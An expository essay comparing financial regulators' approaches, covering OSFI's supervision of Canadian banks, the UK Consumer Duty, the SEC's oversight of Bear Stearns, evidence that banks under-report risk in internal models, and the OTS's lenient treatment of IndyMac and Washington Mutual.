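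Canadian banking was also concentrated, with six banks holding about 90% of bank assets. Arjani and Paulin estimate that these banks earned 25% to 30% on equity in their domestic personal and commercial business in 2006, so they had a lot to lose if a gamble failed. Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, trace the country's stability to institutions established in the early nineteenth century. If they are right, another country could adopt all of OSFI's rules and guidance and become little more stable.

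The evidence for supervision itself is mostly testimony. Dickson thought how supervisors did their job mattered at least as much as the rules. Canada's Auditor General examined OSFI after the crisis and found that it supervised the six big banks adequately, according to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2011). The same audit found that nobody regularly checked whether significant parts of the regulatory framework worked, and that OSFI needed to update its pay and training to attract and keep qualified staff. Arjani and Paulin credit the authorities with encouraging careful risk management, but Arjani worked at OSFI and Paulin at the Bank of Canada.

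Canada's survival alone does not show how much each of these explanations matters. All six big banks had the same supervisor, OSFI, the same mortgage rules and the same kind of cap, and all six survived, so there is no Canadian bank without OSFI supervision to compare them with. International studies provide more variation, but deposits are much easier to measure than the quality of supervision.

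The explanations also overlap. Ratnovski and Huang suggest that Canadian banks needed less wholesale money partly because their assets grew more slowly than those of American banks, and the cap may have been one reason for the slower growth. Australia's four big banks also needed no rescue, though their liquid assets covered only 60% of their short-term funding, compared with 237% in Canada. Dickson told the trade magazine Risk, in a *Q&A*, that "you can't really point to any one reason".

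Canada is therefore good evidence that a banking system can be stable under a principles-based supervisor, but weak evidence that the principles made it stable. It provides no evidence for using principles without numerical limits. The C.D. Howe Institute (2024), a Canadian think tank, has also warned against treating nearly 30 years without a significant bank failure as proof that the framework works.

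### The Consumer Duty

OSFI could talk regularly to six banks that held most of the system's assets. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so its Consumer Duty makes the firms do much of the checking themselves. The Duty added a twelfth principle to the eleven that the FCA had inherited from the FSA: a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers to pursue their financial objectives. The FCA divides good outcomes into four areas:

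- *Products and services.* A firm designs each product for a defined group of customers and sells it to people in that group.
- *Price and value.* What customers pay is reasonable for what they get.
- *Consumer understanding.* Customers get information they can use to make a decision.
- *Consumer support.* Customers can get help, complain, switch or cancel without unreasonable obstacles.

None of these sets a number comparable to OSFI's multiple of 20. A lender has to decide what fair value means for its own loans and produce evidence that customers receive it. Before the Duty took effect, the FCA reviewed how 14 mostly large firms assessed fair value. Brown's *Consumer Duty* reports that some could not show why their products provided it.

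Firms must also monitor outcomes continuously, using sources such as complaints, sales figures and tests of whether customers understand a document. Oxera's *Consumer Duty board reports* explains that the board receives an annual report on the results, any evidence of poor outcomes, what the firm did about them, and whether its future strategy fits the Duty. Smaller firms can use fewer indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026).

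### Making named managers responsible

A separate set of rules, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, makes individuals answerable for what their firms do. It began with banks in 2016 and reached most other FCA-regulated firms in 2019. A regulator must approve each senior manager, whose responsibilities are set out in writing. If the firm breaks a requirement in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them. When the Duty arrived, the FCA added a matching conduct rule that requires managers and staff within its scope to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

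The regime makes it harder for executives to argue that a failure was nobody's job. But the regulator still has to prove that somebody acted unreasonably, the same problem that defeated the FSA's lawyers over the RBS takeover. Parliament originally legislated to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect.

The FCA has since been simplifying the regime. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and the FCA's *Consumer Duty requirements review* scheduled a consultation on a second phase for later that year. The FCA has also stopped requiring firms to appoint a board member as "champion" of the Duty.

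### Results, costs and uncertainty

The FCA's reviews in 2026 found better governance but weak measurement. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026), the FCA reported in April that boards were examining the annual reports more formally and that firms were using a wider range of data. According to Tuahene's *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow-ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (2026), the FCA had criticised firms in March for reacting to problems instead of anticipating them, overemphasising products' benefits and following up too little with customers.

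Two reviews in July found more basic faults. CMS's *FCA Review* reports that some firms could not show that changes to their products had improved outcomes, and relied too much on complaints, even though customers who never complain may still be getting a poor deal. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports that other firms had never clearly defined a good or poor outcome or explained the thresholds they used to judge one. All four reviews mainly concern how firms run, explain and measure their services, so they are much weaker evidence on whether customers now pay less or buy more suitable products, which is what the Duty is for.

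Firms complain most about uncertainty. In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee criticised the FCA for leaving the Duty unclear. The committee's chairman, Lord Forsyth, linked this to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against firms. He said the service had become a "quasi-regulator" (quoted in Credit Connect's *Committee report warns of risk aversion among financial regulators*). A firm may therefore satisfy the FCA and still lose when a customer complains. Mondaq's *Parliament committee says financial regulators are too risk averse* reports that the committee also thought the FCA did not distinguish enough between retail business and wholesale business, where the customers are mostly other firms.

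The evidence on cost is thinner. In a Lords debate in March 2026, a speaker repeated evidence that compliance costs considerably more in Britain than elsewhere (Westminster Brief's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective*). That comparison covers all financial regulation, so it cannot show what the Duty adds. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Carol Knight, an industry witness, said the FCA seemed to judge proportionality by a firm's size, while the Duty's demands depend on the firm's dealings with consumers. A small adviser who regularly deals with the public may therefore have more to do than a much larger firm that rarely does.

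Consumer advocates, by contrast, told peers that the FCA was falling short of the standard needed to enforce the Duty effectively, according to Insurance Post's *Peers told FCA is not up to standard*. Both complaints can be true, since firms can spend heavily on guessing what a regulator wants even if it seldom punishes anyone.

The FCA has responded partly by publishing examples of good and poor practice. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026), the FCA says these examples create no new requirements but that firms should use them to assess their own approach. The law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *Consumer Duty* (2026) that the FCA intends to use the July findings on monitoring in supervision. Cautious compliance officers will probably treat such examples as rules, much as Black saw happen with the FSA's speeches on fairness.

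The FCA has also agreed to reconsider where the Duty applies. By June 2026 it had consulted on how the Duty applies to customers outside Britain and to chains of firms that make and sell a product together, where firms say work is duplicated. It planned final decisions for the end of the year. It was also testing guides for smaller firms and working with wholesale firms on applying the Duty proportionately. These changes may spare some firms unnecessary work, but firms still covered by the Duty must decide for themselves what counts as a good outcome.

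## Bear Stearns and banks' own measures of risk

OSFI's assets-to-capital multiple treated every dollar of assets alike. Most capital requirements instead adjust for risk, and under Basel II a large bank could make much of that adjustment with its own model. Northern Rock had permission to do this shortly before its run. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered a similar arrangement to investment banks that volunteered for supervision. One of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008 while still meeting the SEC's capital and liquidity requirements. Economists have since compared banks' risk estimates with actual defaults, trading losses and other banks' estimates for the same borrower to see whether banks understate risk when a low estimate saves them money.

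### How a model sets a capital requirement

Under the Basel agreements, a bank calculates the capital it needs for a loan from three numbers:

required capital = size of loan × risk weight × 8%

Riskier loans have higher risk weights. At a risk weight of 100%, a bank must hold £8 million of capital against a loan of £100 million. At 50% it must hold only £4 million, and it can use the other £4 million to support more lending or pay it to shareholders.

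Basel I, the first agreement, set fixed weights in 1988: 0% for cash, 20% for claims on banks in rich countries, 50% for residential mortgages and 100% for company loans. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a secure manufacturer as for a loan to a struggling one, and it could charge the struggling one more interest. The fixed weights therefore encouraged banks to pick the riskier borrowers in each category.

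Basel II, published in 2004, was meant to remove that incentive. A bank with an approved model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose. A formula written by the regulators converts these estimates into the risk weight. Banks without approved models use a standard approach with mostly fixed weights.

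Small changes in a bank's risk estimates can save it a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos calculate in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014) that cutting the estimated probability of default on a typical large loan from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers its risk weight from about 90% to 75%. On a £100 million loan, this would reduce the required capital from £7.2 million to £6 million.

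Regulators accepted banks' estimates because banks know their borrowers better than any official. The regulator still wrote the formula but let each bank decide how to estimate the inputs, much as a principle lets a firm decide how to meet a duty. Supervisors had to approve each model and keep checking it, which was a large task because many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

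### The SEC's voluntary programme

The SEC regulates American broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. In 2004 no agency had overall responsibility for the holding companies that owned the largest independent broker-dealers. Under the SEC's new Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, a holding company could agree to let the SEC supervise the whole group. In return, its broker-dealer could calculate its capital with models and stress scenarios instead of the SEC's standard ratios.

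Firms had two reasons to join, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that Senator Charles Grassley requested after the collapse. The model-based method gave them more favourable capital treatment, and European Union law could have restricted the European business of any group that had no home regulator supervising the whole group. The SEC directly supervised five groups: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Citigroup and JP Morgan used the same capital method, but the Federal Reserve already supervised them.

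Each of the five had to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets and enough liquidity to last a year without unsecured borrowing. Under 2006 agreements between the SEC and Britain's FSA, Bear Stearns also had to hold $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities. The other four, which were larger, had to hold $10 billion each. The programme set no limit on leverage.

About 25 SEC staff ran the programme. A team of three monitored each firm, half as many people as the FSA had assigned to HSBC, although the SEC also had a few separate inspectors. The SEC admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its staff had finished inspecting them. Staff also let the firms' internal auditors do risk-control work that the SEC's rule reserved for external auditors.

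### What SEC staff knew about Bear Stearns

When Bear Stearns joined in November 2005, SEC staff already knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had at times exceeded the firm's own limits, but they made no effort to restrict those holdings. They also knew that the firm borrowed heavily. Its assets reached about 33 times its capital before the collapse, far above the 20 that OSFI normally allowed Canadian banks, though the two measures differ somewhat. In early 2006 staff believed that Bear Stearns was still adjusting its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which suggests window dressing, or temporarily changing a reported figure around the date it is measured. Staff did not ask the firm to reduce its leverage.

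The firm's risk management was weakest in mortgages, its main business. Its risk managers were experts in complicated derivatives rather than mortgages, there were too few of them, and key people left at critical times. The risk managers sat at the same desk as the traders whose risks they were supposed to check. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, thought this made it easier for them to communicate with the traders but harder to stay independent. He concluded that the firm should have finished reviewing its mortgage models before the subprime crisis, but that the review was still unfinished when the firm collapsed.

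Kyle also found that value at risk, the main risk figure Bear Stearns reported, differed from the risk its traders thought they were taking, because the traders and the risk managers used different models. Value at risk estimates the largest loss a portfolio should suffer over a given period at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99 days out of 100. Kyle thought the firm used it more for regulatory reporting than for managing its own risks. This undermines a basic reason for trusting an internal model, which is that the firm relies on it too.

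In 2006, problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary showed SEC staff the risks that became the subprime crisis less than a year later. The staff did not press the firm to plan for a collapse of the subprime market. Bear Stearns added a scenario for a housing-led recession only towards the end of 2007, when it already held many mortgage assets that were hard to sell.

Two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns collapsed in June 2007 after subprime losses. The firm had lent to one of them against mortgage securities, and would bear the loss if those securities fell further. Kyle argued that Bear Stearns should therefore have held at least as much capital as if it owned the securities. He found no evidence that SEC staff had pushed for this.

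He also found no evidence that staff had required or informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise new capital before March 2008, and the firm raised none in 2007 or 2008. Staff seemed to believe they could not demand more while the firm's capital ratio was above 10%. But under Basel II, supervisors were expected to step in early and to ask for more than the minimum if a bank's risks justified it. The FSA had made much the same mistake at HBOS.

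### The collapse and the end of the programme

At the start of March 2008, Bear Stearns held about $21 billion of liquidity, more than four times its requirement. In the week of 10 March, rumours spread that it was running short of cash, and lenders then refused to renew even loans backed by high-quality securities. On 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency money through JP Morgan, which agreed two days later to buy the firm.

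The SEC designed its liquidity requirement assuming that a firm with good collateral could still borrow against it. Bear Stearns' own planning was more realistic, though not good enough to save the bank. From November 2006 the firm tried to arrange secured loans in advance, and it tracked its expected cash flows over 60 days, which is closer than a year to how long a liquidity crisis lasts.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, described Bear Stearns as a well-capitalised firm that had lost the confidence of its lenders. The auditors replied that lenders may have lost confidence partly because the firm had too little capital for a business that relied on borrowing. The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit flawed and argued that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. It still accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. The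 auditors did not claim that weak oversight had caused the collapse.

The programme lasted another six months. On 15 September, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch announced its sale to Bank of America. Six days later, the Federal Reserve approved plans by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies under its supervision. Cox ended the programme on 26 September.

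SEC Chairman Cox concluded in his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". Firms could leave the programme whenever they liked, which he thought had weakened the SEC's perceived authority. This may help to explain why staff were so reluctant to demand capital. But a firm that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and risked restrictions in Europe, so the SEC had more bargaining power than Cox implied. Several of the failings, such as admitting firms before inspecting them properly, could have occurred just as easily under a compulsory scheme.

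### Did the 2004 rule let leverage soar?

Many people blame the rule that created the programme. They say that before 2004 the SEC capped investment banks' debt at 15 times their capital, and that the banks borrowed 30 times their capital or more once it removed the cap. Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division that later ran the programme, lent the argument credibility in August 2008, when he blamed the big broker-dealers' losses on too little capital and a lack of limits on debt.

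Under the old rule, a broker-dealer had to either keep its debt below 15 times its net capital or hold net capital of at least 2% of a total based largely on what its customers owed it, with a minimum of $250,000. Only the first test limited leverage. Both tests applied to the broker-dealer, whereas the figure of 33 for Bear Stearns describes the whole group.

Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division from 2006, made these points in 2009 and added that the big firms had already been using the second test for years. He was defending his own division, but the economist Andrew Lo later agreed with him and used the story as an example of how a mistaken explanation of the crisis had spread. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published figures showing that some of the groups had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006.

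The rule therefore did not remove a cap that had been constraining the groups. But the SEC can still be criticized for not making a leverage limit a condition of joining when it took responsibility for whole groups in 2004. American bank regulators already imposed such a limit on banks. The SEC instead relied on risk-weighted capital and allowed the broker-dealers to use models that lowered their own capital requirements.

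### Do banks under-report their risks?

Researchers cannot tell from one failed firm whether banks' internal models are generally biased. A low risk estimate may also be correct, so they need something to compare it with.

Behn and colleagues compared banks' risk estimates during Germany's introduction of Basel II. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted internal models, which supervisors approved gradually, one loan portfolio at a time. Two banks lending to the same company could therefore both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year when only one bank's estimate determined that bank's capital requirement. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

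The estimates were also too low. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated probability of default on loans under approved models was 1.8%, but the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% in every year. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks charged average interest of 8.8% on the loans under approved models and 7.9% on loans still under the standard approach, which suggests that they knew the loans under approved models were risky.

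Banks underestimated risk more on loans made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated risk did not change significantly. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They do not accuse the banks of fraud, since a bank can get a low estimate by choosing among defensible assumptions.

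Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, looked beyond Germany to 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's models, the ratio of its risk-weighted assets to its total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5%. For the average bank, this raised the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

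Mariathasan and Merrouche found that the fall in reported risk was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was smaller in countries with strong external audit rules and larger where one supervisor had many model-using banks to watch. The fall could have an innocent explanation, since a bank may have moved into safer assets, measured its risks more accurately, or made an honest mistake in its models, but honest mistakes would not obviously follow this pattern. Reported risk also usually rose before a bank failed, but it fell at weakly capitalised banks that used their own models.

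The evidence against a move into safer assets is weaker. When Mariathasan and Merrouche accounted for loan type, the sample shrank to 148 observations and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant, although it remained for weakly capitalised banks. They conclude only that strategic modelling explains part of the fall.

Plosser and Santos could make an unusually direct comparison because groups of American and foreign banks often share a single large loan. From 2010 to 2013, up to 15 very large banks reported their risk estimates for the same loans to US regulators, covering 7,569 borrowers. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the middle estimate for each loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A Tier 1 ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated probability of default 0.07 percentage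 points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point.

A bank with little capital may be less cautious, and so sincerely more optimistic about its borrowers. Plosser and Santos tested this by following the same banks over time, and the link with capital remained. It was stronger for private companies, where there is less public information and a bank has more room for judgement. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that the estimates left out relevant information. These results call for some caution because some of the banks were still in a trial period. They had a reason to develop favourable models, but their estimates did not yet affect how much capital they needed.

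Banks' own measures of risk can be tested more quickly in trading than in lending. If a bank reports value at risk at the 99% level, its losses should exceed the reported figure on about one trading day in 100, or 0.63 times a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at large American, European and Canadian institutions from 2002 to 2013. The overall average was 0.54 a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but the rate was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

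Sudden market falls explain some of the breaches in the crisis, but breaches also rose after a bank lost capital. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized change in the sample, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. The link was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable figures.

The penalties may have led to more breaches among banks that had just crossed the regulatory threshold. Regulators treat up to four breaches in a year as acceptable. A fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank has a stronger reason to be careful at four breaches than at five, when it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. Some of that difference could come from banks whose models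 were already bad, but Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change so sharply between four breaches and five.

These studies cover different countries and kinds of asset and use different methods, but all found that banks reported less risk when they were short of capital. None of the researchers could observe what bankers intended. Behn and colleagues found the most under-reporting on the safest loans, while Plosser and Santos found a stronger effect on risky ones, and both explained their result by the shape of the same Basel formula. The findings may be compatible, because Behn and colleagues measured proportional differences and Plosser and Santos measured percentage points. But because the formula's shape can explain either pattern, neither pattern is strong evidence for that explanation, and the link with capital is more convincing.

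### Why regulators kept the models and added limits

Internal models can be useful even if some of their estimates are wrong. Behn and colleagues found that approved models were better than unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. A model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate the risk of all of them. Fixed weights treat every company in a category the same, so they cannot rank companies within it. Banks with approved models also increased their lending most to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had hoped, although the estimates for these companies were the most likely to be too low.

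Mariathasan and Merrouche compared the risk-weighted ratio with a plain leverage ratio as predictors of bank failure under Basel II in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10*, an earlier version of their work. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was better when that risk was high. Regulators therefore have a reason to use both, since they do not know in advance which conditions a bank will face.

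Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis, did roughly this. It kept internal models but added a leverage ratio, under which a bank needs Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of its total exposures. In 2017 the Basel Committee also agreed an output floor, which countries have been phasing in. The floor stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £50 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs £5.8 billion of capital rather than £4 billion.

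In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed going further by having large American banks stop using internal models for credit risk, while keeping them for trading risk.

A floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low risk estimate, but it also reduces the reward for holding assets that really are safe. A strict leverage ratio can bring back the main fault of Basel I, because a bank that needs the same capital for any asset has a reason to choose riskier ones. Banks can also misreport leverage. Bear Stearns seems to have adjusted its balance sheet before reporting dates, and Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research showing that banks overvalued their mortgage assets, which makes their capital look larger than it is.

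Regulators can also penalise bad estimates directly, as they do for trading. In 2025, after US banks had their highest number of value-at-risk breaches since 2021, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. But a trading model's estimates can be checked against results every day, while a bank may wait years to learn whether its estimates of default were too low. Plosser and Santos noted that banks in their sample faced no specified penalty for poor credit models, and argued that any penalty would have to exceed what a bank could expect to save by under-reporting risk.

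## Washington Mutual, IndyMac and the regulator that banks could choose

Investment banks could leave the SEC's programme, and Cox thought this had weakened it. Ordinary American banks could also leave one regulator for another, by changing their operating licence. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), an agency funded mainly by fees from the institutions it supervised. The next year two other mortgage lenders under the OTS, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed, and the government rescued the insurer AIG, which the OTS also oversaw. The OTS was certainly lenient. Critics concluded that the industry had captured it, though a regulator can be lenient for several other reasons.

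### Charters and fees

An American bank operates under a charter from either a state or the federal government. A national charter puts a commercial bank under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A state charter puts it under the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Thrifts, also called savings and loans, are lenders whose charters require them to hold most of their assets in mortgages. Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to charter and supervise thrifts.

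Defenders of this system argue that competition between regulators removes unnecessary rules and lets a bank escape an overbearing official. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 of a "competition for laxity". The legal differences between charters have since narrowed, so banks care more about fees and how accessible a regulator seems, and state banking departments advertise their accessibility.

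The OTS collected $267.3 million in regular fees in 2008. Washington Mutual paid between 12% and 15% of the agency's fee income from 2003 to 2008, which would be roughly $32 million to $40 million of the 2008 total. If the bank had switched to a national charter, the OTS would have lost those fees. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge banks for examinations.

Countrywide was supervised by the OCC and the Federal Reserve before it moved to the OTS. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, cited in *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), it left because the OCC was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. This is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, though it is evidence only of what Countrywide wanted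 from the OTS and doesn't establish what the OTS did in return.

The OTS oversaw the whole AIG group because AIG owned a small thrift. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies. A London-based unit of AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts that obliged it to cover losses on securities, many of them backed by mortgages. In September 2008 the buyers demanded more collateral than AIG could raise, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. In March 2009 the OTS's acting director told senators that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps before December 2005. The OTS mainly examined mortgage lenders and had little experience of such contracts, so AIG is better evidence that the agency lacked expertise than that it favoured the firms it supervised.

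### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, needed capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets to count as "well capitalised". Below that level, it would have needed the FDIC's permission to accept brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers and place with banks. In spring 2008 its auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections that would have reduced IndyMac's capital ratio for 31 March to below 10%.

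On 9 May IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's western regional director whether the bank could count new money from its parent company as though it had arrived by the end of March. The director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to reach the threshold, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009). The auditor had never seen such a case and accepted the entry only because the OTS had approved it. Nine weeks later the OTS closed IndyMac, whose failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. The backdating let the bank keep using brokered deposits and hid how weak it was, but it cannot explain a loss of that size.

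The OTS removed regional director Darrel Dochow from his post, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac*. The inspector general then examined five more thrifts that had backdated capital. At one, the OTS's senior deputy director had ordered the backdating. At another, OTS staff objected beforehand, but the thrift went ahead and the OTS let the figures stand. The OTS learned of the backdating at the other three only afterwards, and made one of them correct its accounts.

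An OTS spokesman said each entry would have been acceptable if the parent company had recorded a valid promise to pay, so the only issue was "a piece of paper in a file" (International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*). IndyMac's parent had about $18.3 million in cash on 31 March. But without a binding promise, it could have spent that money on something else, and its board had intended the $50 million for the second quarter.

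### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual had more than $300 billion in assets, over 60% of them in home loans, including many option ARMs. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, attributed the bank's failure mainly to a high-risk lending strategy with loose standards and poor controls.

OTS examiners had noticed most of this. From 2003 to 2008 they sent the bank 193 memoranda containing 545 findings, including 67 criticisms, the most serious grade. In 2003 they reported that the bank's own reviewers had found an error rate of 29% in loans from outside brokers and lenders, against a limit of 8%. In 2005 they warned that the strong market might be hiding higher credit risk. In 2007 they noted that 14 employees were responsible for overseeing more than 34,000 brokers.

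The OTS nevertheless gave Washington Mutual an overall rating of 2, meaning "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007. This rating, known as a CAMELS rating, runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (extremely unsafe). American examiners также score a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk separately on the same scale. Examiners told the inspectors general that it would have been difficult to give Washington Mutual a worse score for its assets while the bank was making money and borrowers were paying. But the OTS's own guidance said that recent profits were not enough to justify a good score.

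The OTS also relied largely on the bank's own computer system to track whether it had fixed the problems. The inspectors general asked about 39 criticisms that still seemed open. Sixteen dated from 2008 and were unresolved when the bank failed. The OTS produced documents or handwritten notes to show that it had closed another 16. For the remaining seven, it either had no evidence of closure or had replaced the finding with a new one on the same subject. Washington Mutual made almost $618 billion of home loans between 2005 and 2007, while examiners kept repeating their findings about its lending standards.

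The OTS took its first enforcement action over Washington Mutual's soundness in 2008, after the losses had started. It lowered the bank's rating to 3 in February and asked the board to pass a resolution promising improvements. The bank's own regulatory relations officer drafted the text. Two OTS regional managers objected that it required no specific corrections, but the western regional director approved it, less than two months before he approved IndyMac's backdating. A stronger agreement followed in the summer. The OTS dropped an outside review of the board at the bank's request, and officials signed the document on 7 September. Depositors then withdrew $16.7 billion in eight days. The OTS closed the bank on 25 September, and the FDIC sold it to JP Morgan for $1.89 billion. The sale spared the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC estimated that liquidating the bank would have cost $41.5 billion,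 enough to empty the fund.

The FDIC had wanted to examine the bank more closely, but an agreement between the agencies required it to show that the risk was high before it could get access, and it needed access to show this. The OTS resisted its requests and, when it let FDIC examiners in, limited their review of home loan files. The bank's good ratings also kept its deposit insurance premiums low.

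### Why was the OTS so lenient?

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed the agencies' emails and interviewed more than two dozen people. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), its staff blamed a culture of deference to the bank's managers, demoralised examiners whose superiors did not support them, and a habit of letting short-term profits excuse risk. They thought conflicts of interest might also have contributed. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) presented these findings as regulatory capture. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, pointed out that the head of the OTS had called Washington Mutual his "biggest constituent", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*.

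The fees gave the OTS a motive, but three other explanations would account for much of its behaviour. Officials may have shared the bankers' confidence. They may have lacked staff or skill. Or political leaders may have wanted light regulation, in which case the agency was carrying out their policy.

A shortage of staff is the least convincing explanation for the failure of supervision at Washington Mutual. The OTS spent 17,825 hours on the examination that began in March 2003 and more than 31,000 on each of the two that began in 2007. Its examiners visited the bank often, while Northern Rock's supervisors barely visited theirs, and they wrote down what was wrong. Following up with a formal order would have needed few extra people.

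Shared belief explains the conduct of senior officials better than that of examiners, who recorded their doubts for years. The FDIC is a rough comparison for the OTS because it had billions at stake and took no examination fees. It noticed growing risk at the bank in late 2004 but did not challenge the overall rating until 2008. That year it also decided against using its own enforcement powers because the procedure was so cumbersome. An agency without the OTS's financial motive was therefore also slow, although it relied partly on the OTS for information.

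There is also some evidence of political direction. In November 2008 the Washington Post described the OTS's "aggressively deregulatory stance" towards mortgage lenders (summarised in Calculated Risk, 2008, *WaPo*). Such a policy would have favoured thrifts regardless of how much they paid in fees.

The OTS did issue one formal order against Washington Mutual, its biggest payer, in October 2007, requiring the bank to improve its controls against money laundering. This is only weak evidence of independence, because federal law obliges regulators to issue such an order when a bank fails to maintain the required procedures. The OTS could choose how to act on lending standards, and it made informal requests. Other mandatory restrictions start when a bank's capital falls below the "well capitalised" level, but Washington Mutual stayed above that level until the day it closed.

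The IndyMac case comes closest to proving capture, because a senior official approved a misleading entry that helped the bank and hid its condition from everyone else, but he may have wanted to prevent a run. Capture, deregulatory policy and excessive trust in the bank's managers could each explain how the regulator treated Washington Mutual, and all three probably contributed.

### Two examiners for the same bank

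Comparing regulators across banks does not settle the matter, because banks choose their regulators. If one agency's banks fail more often, it may be lenient or it may simply attract riskier banks. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners took turns to rate. The turns came every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, on a schedule that did not depend on the bank's condition. The data ran from 1996 to 2010 and covered banks that had scored 1 or 2 at their previous examination. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

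rating = bank's usual level + general level that quarter + β × federal + error

Here "federal" equals 1 when a federal agency leads the examination and 0 when the state does. The equation compares each bank only with itself, so β measures the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners gave worse ratings, by about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's ratings over time. They made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, reversing some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

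Under the tougher federal examiners, the banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as window dressing.

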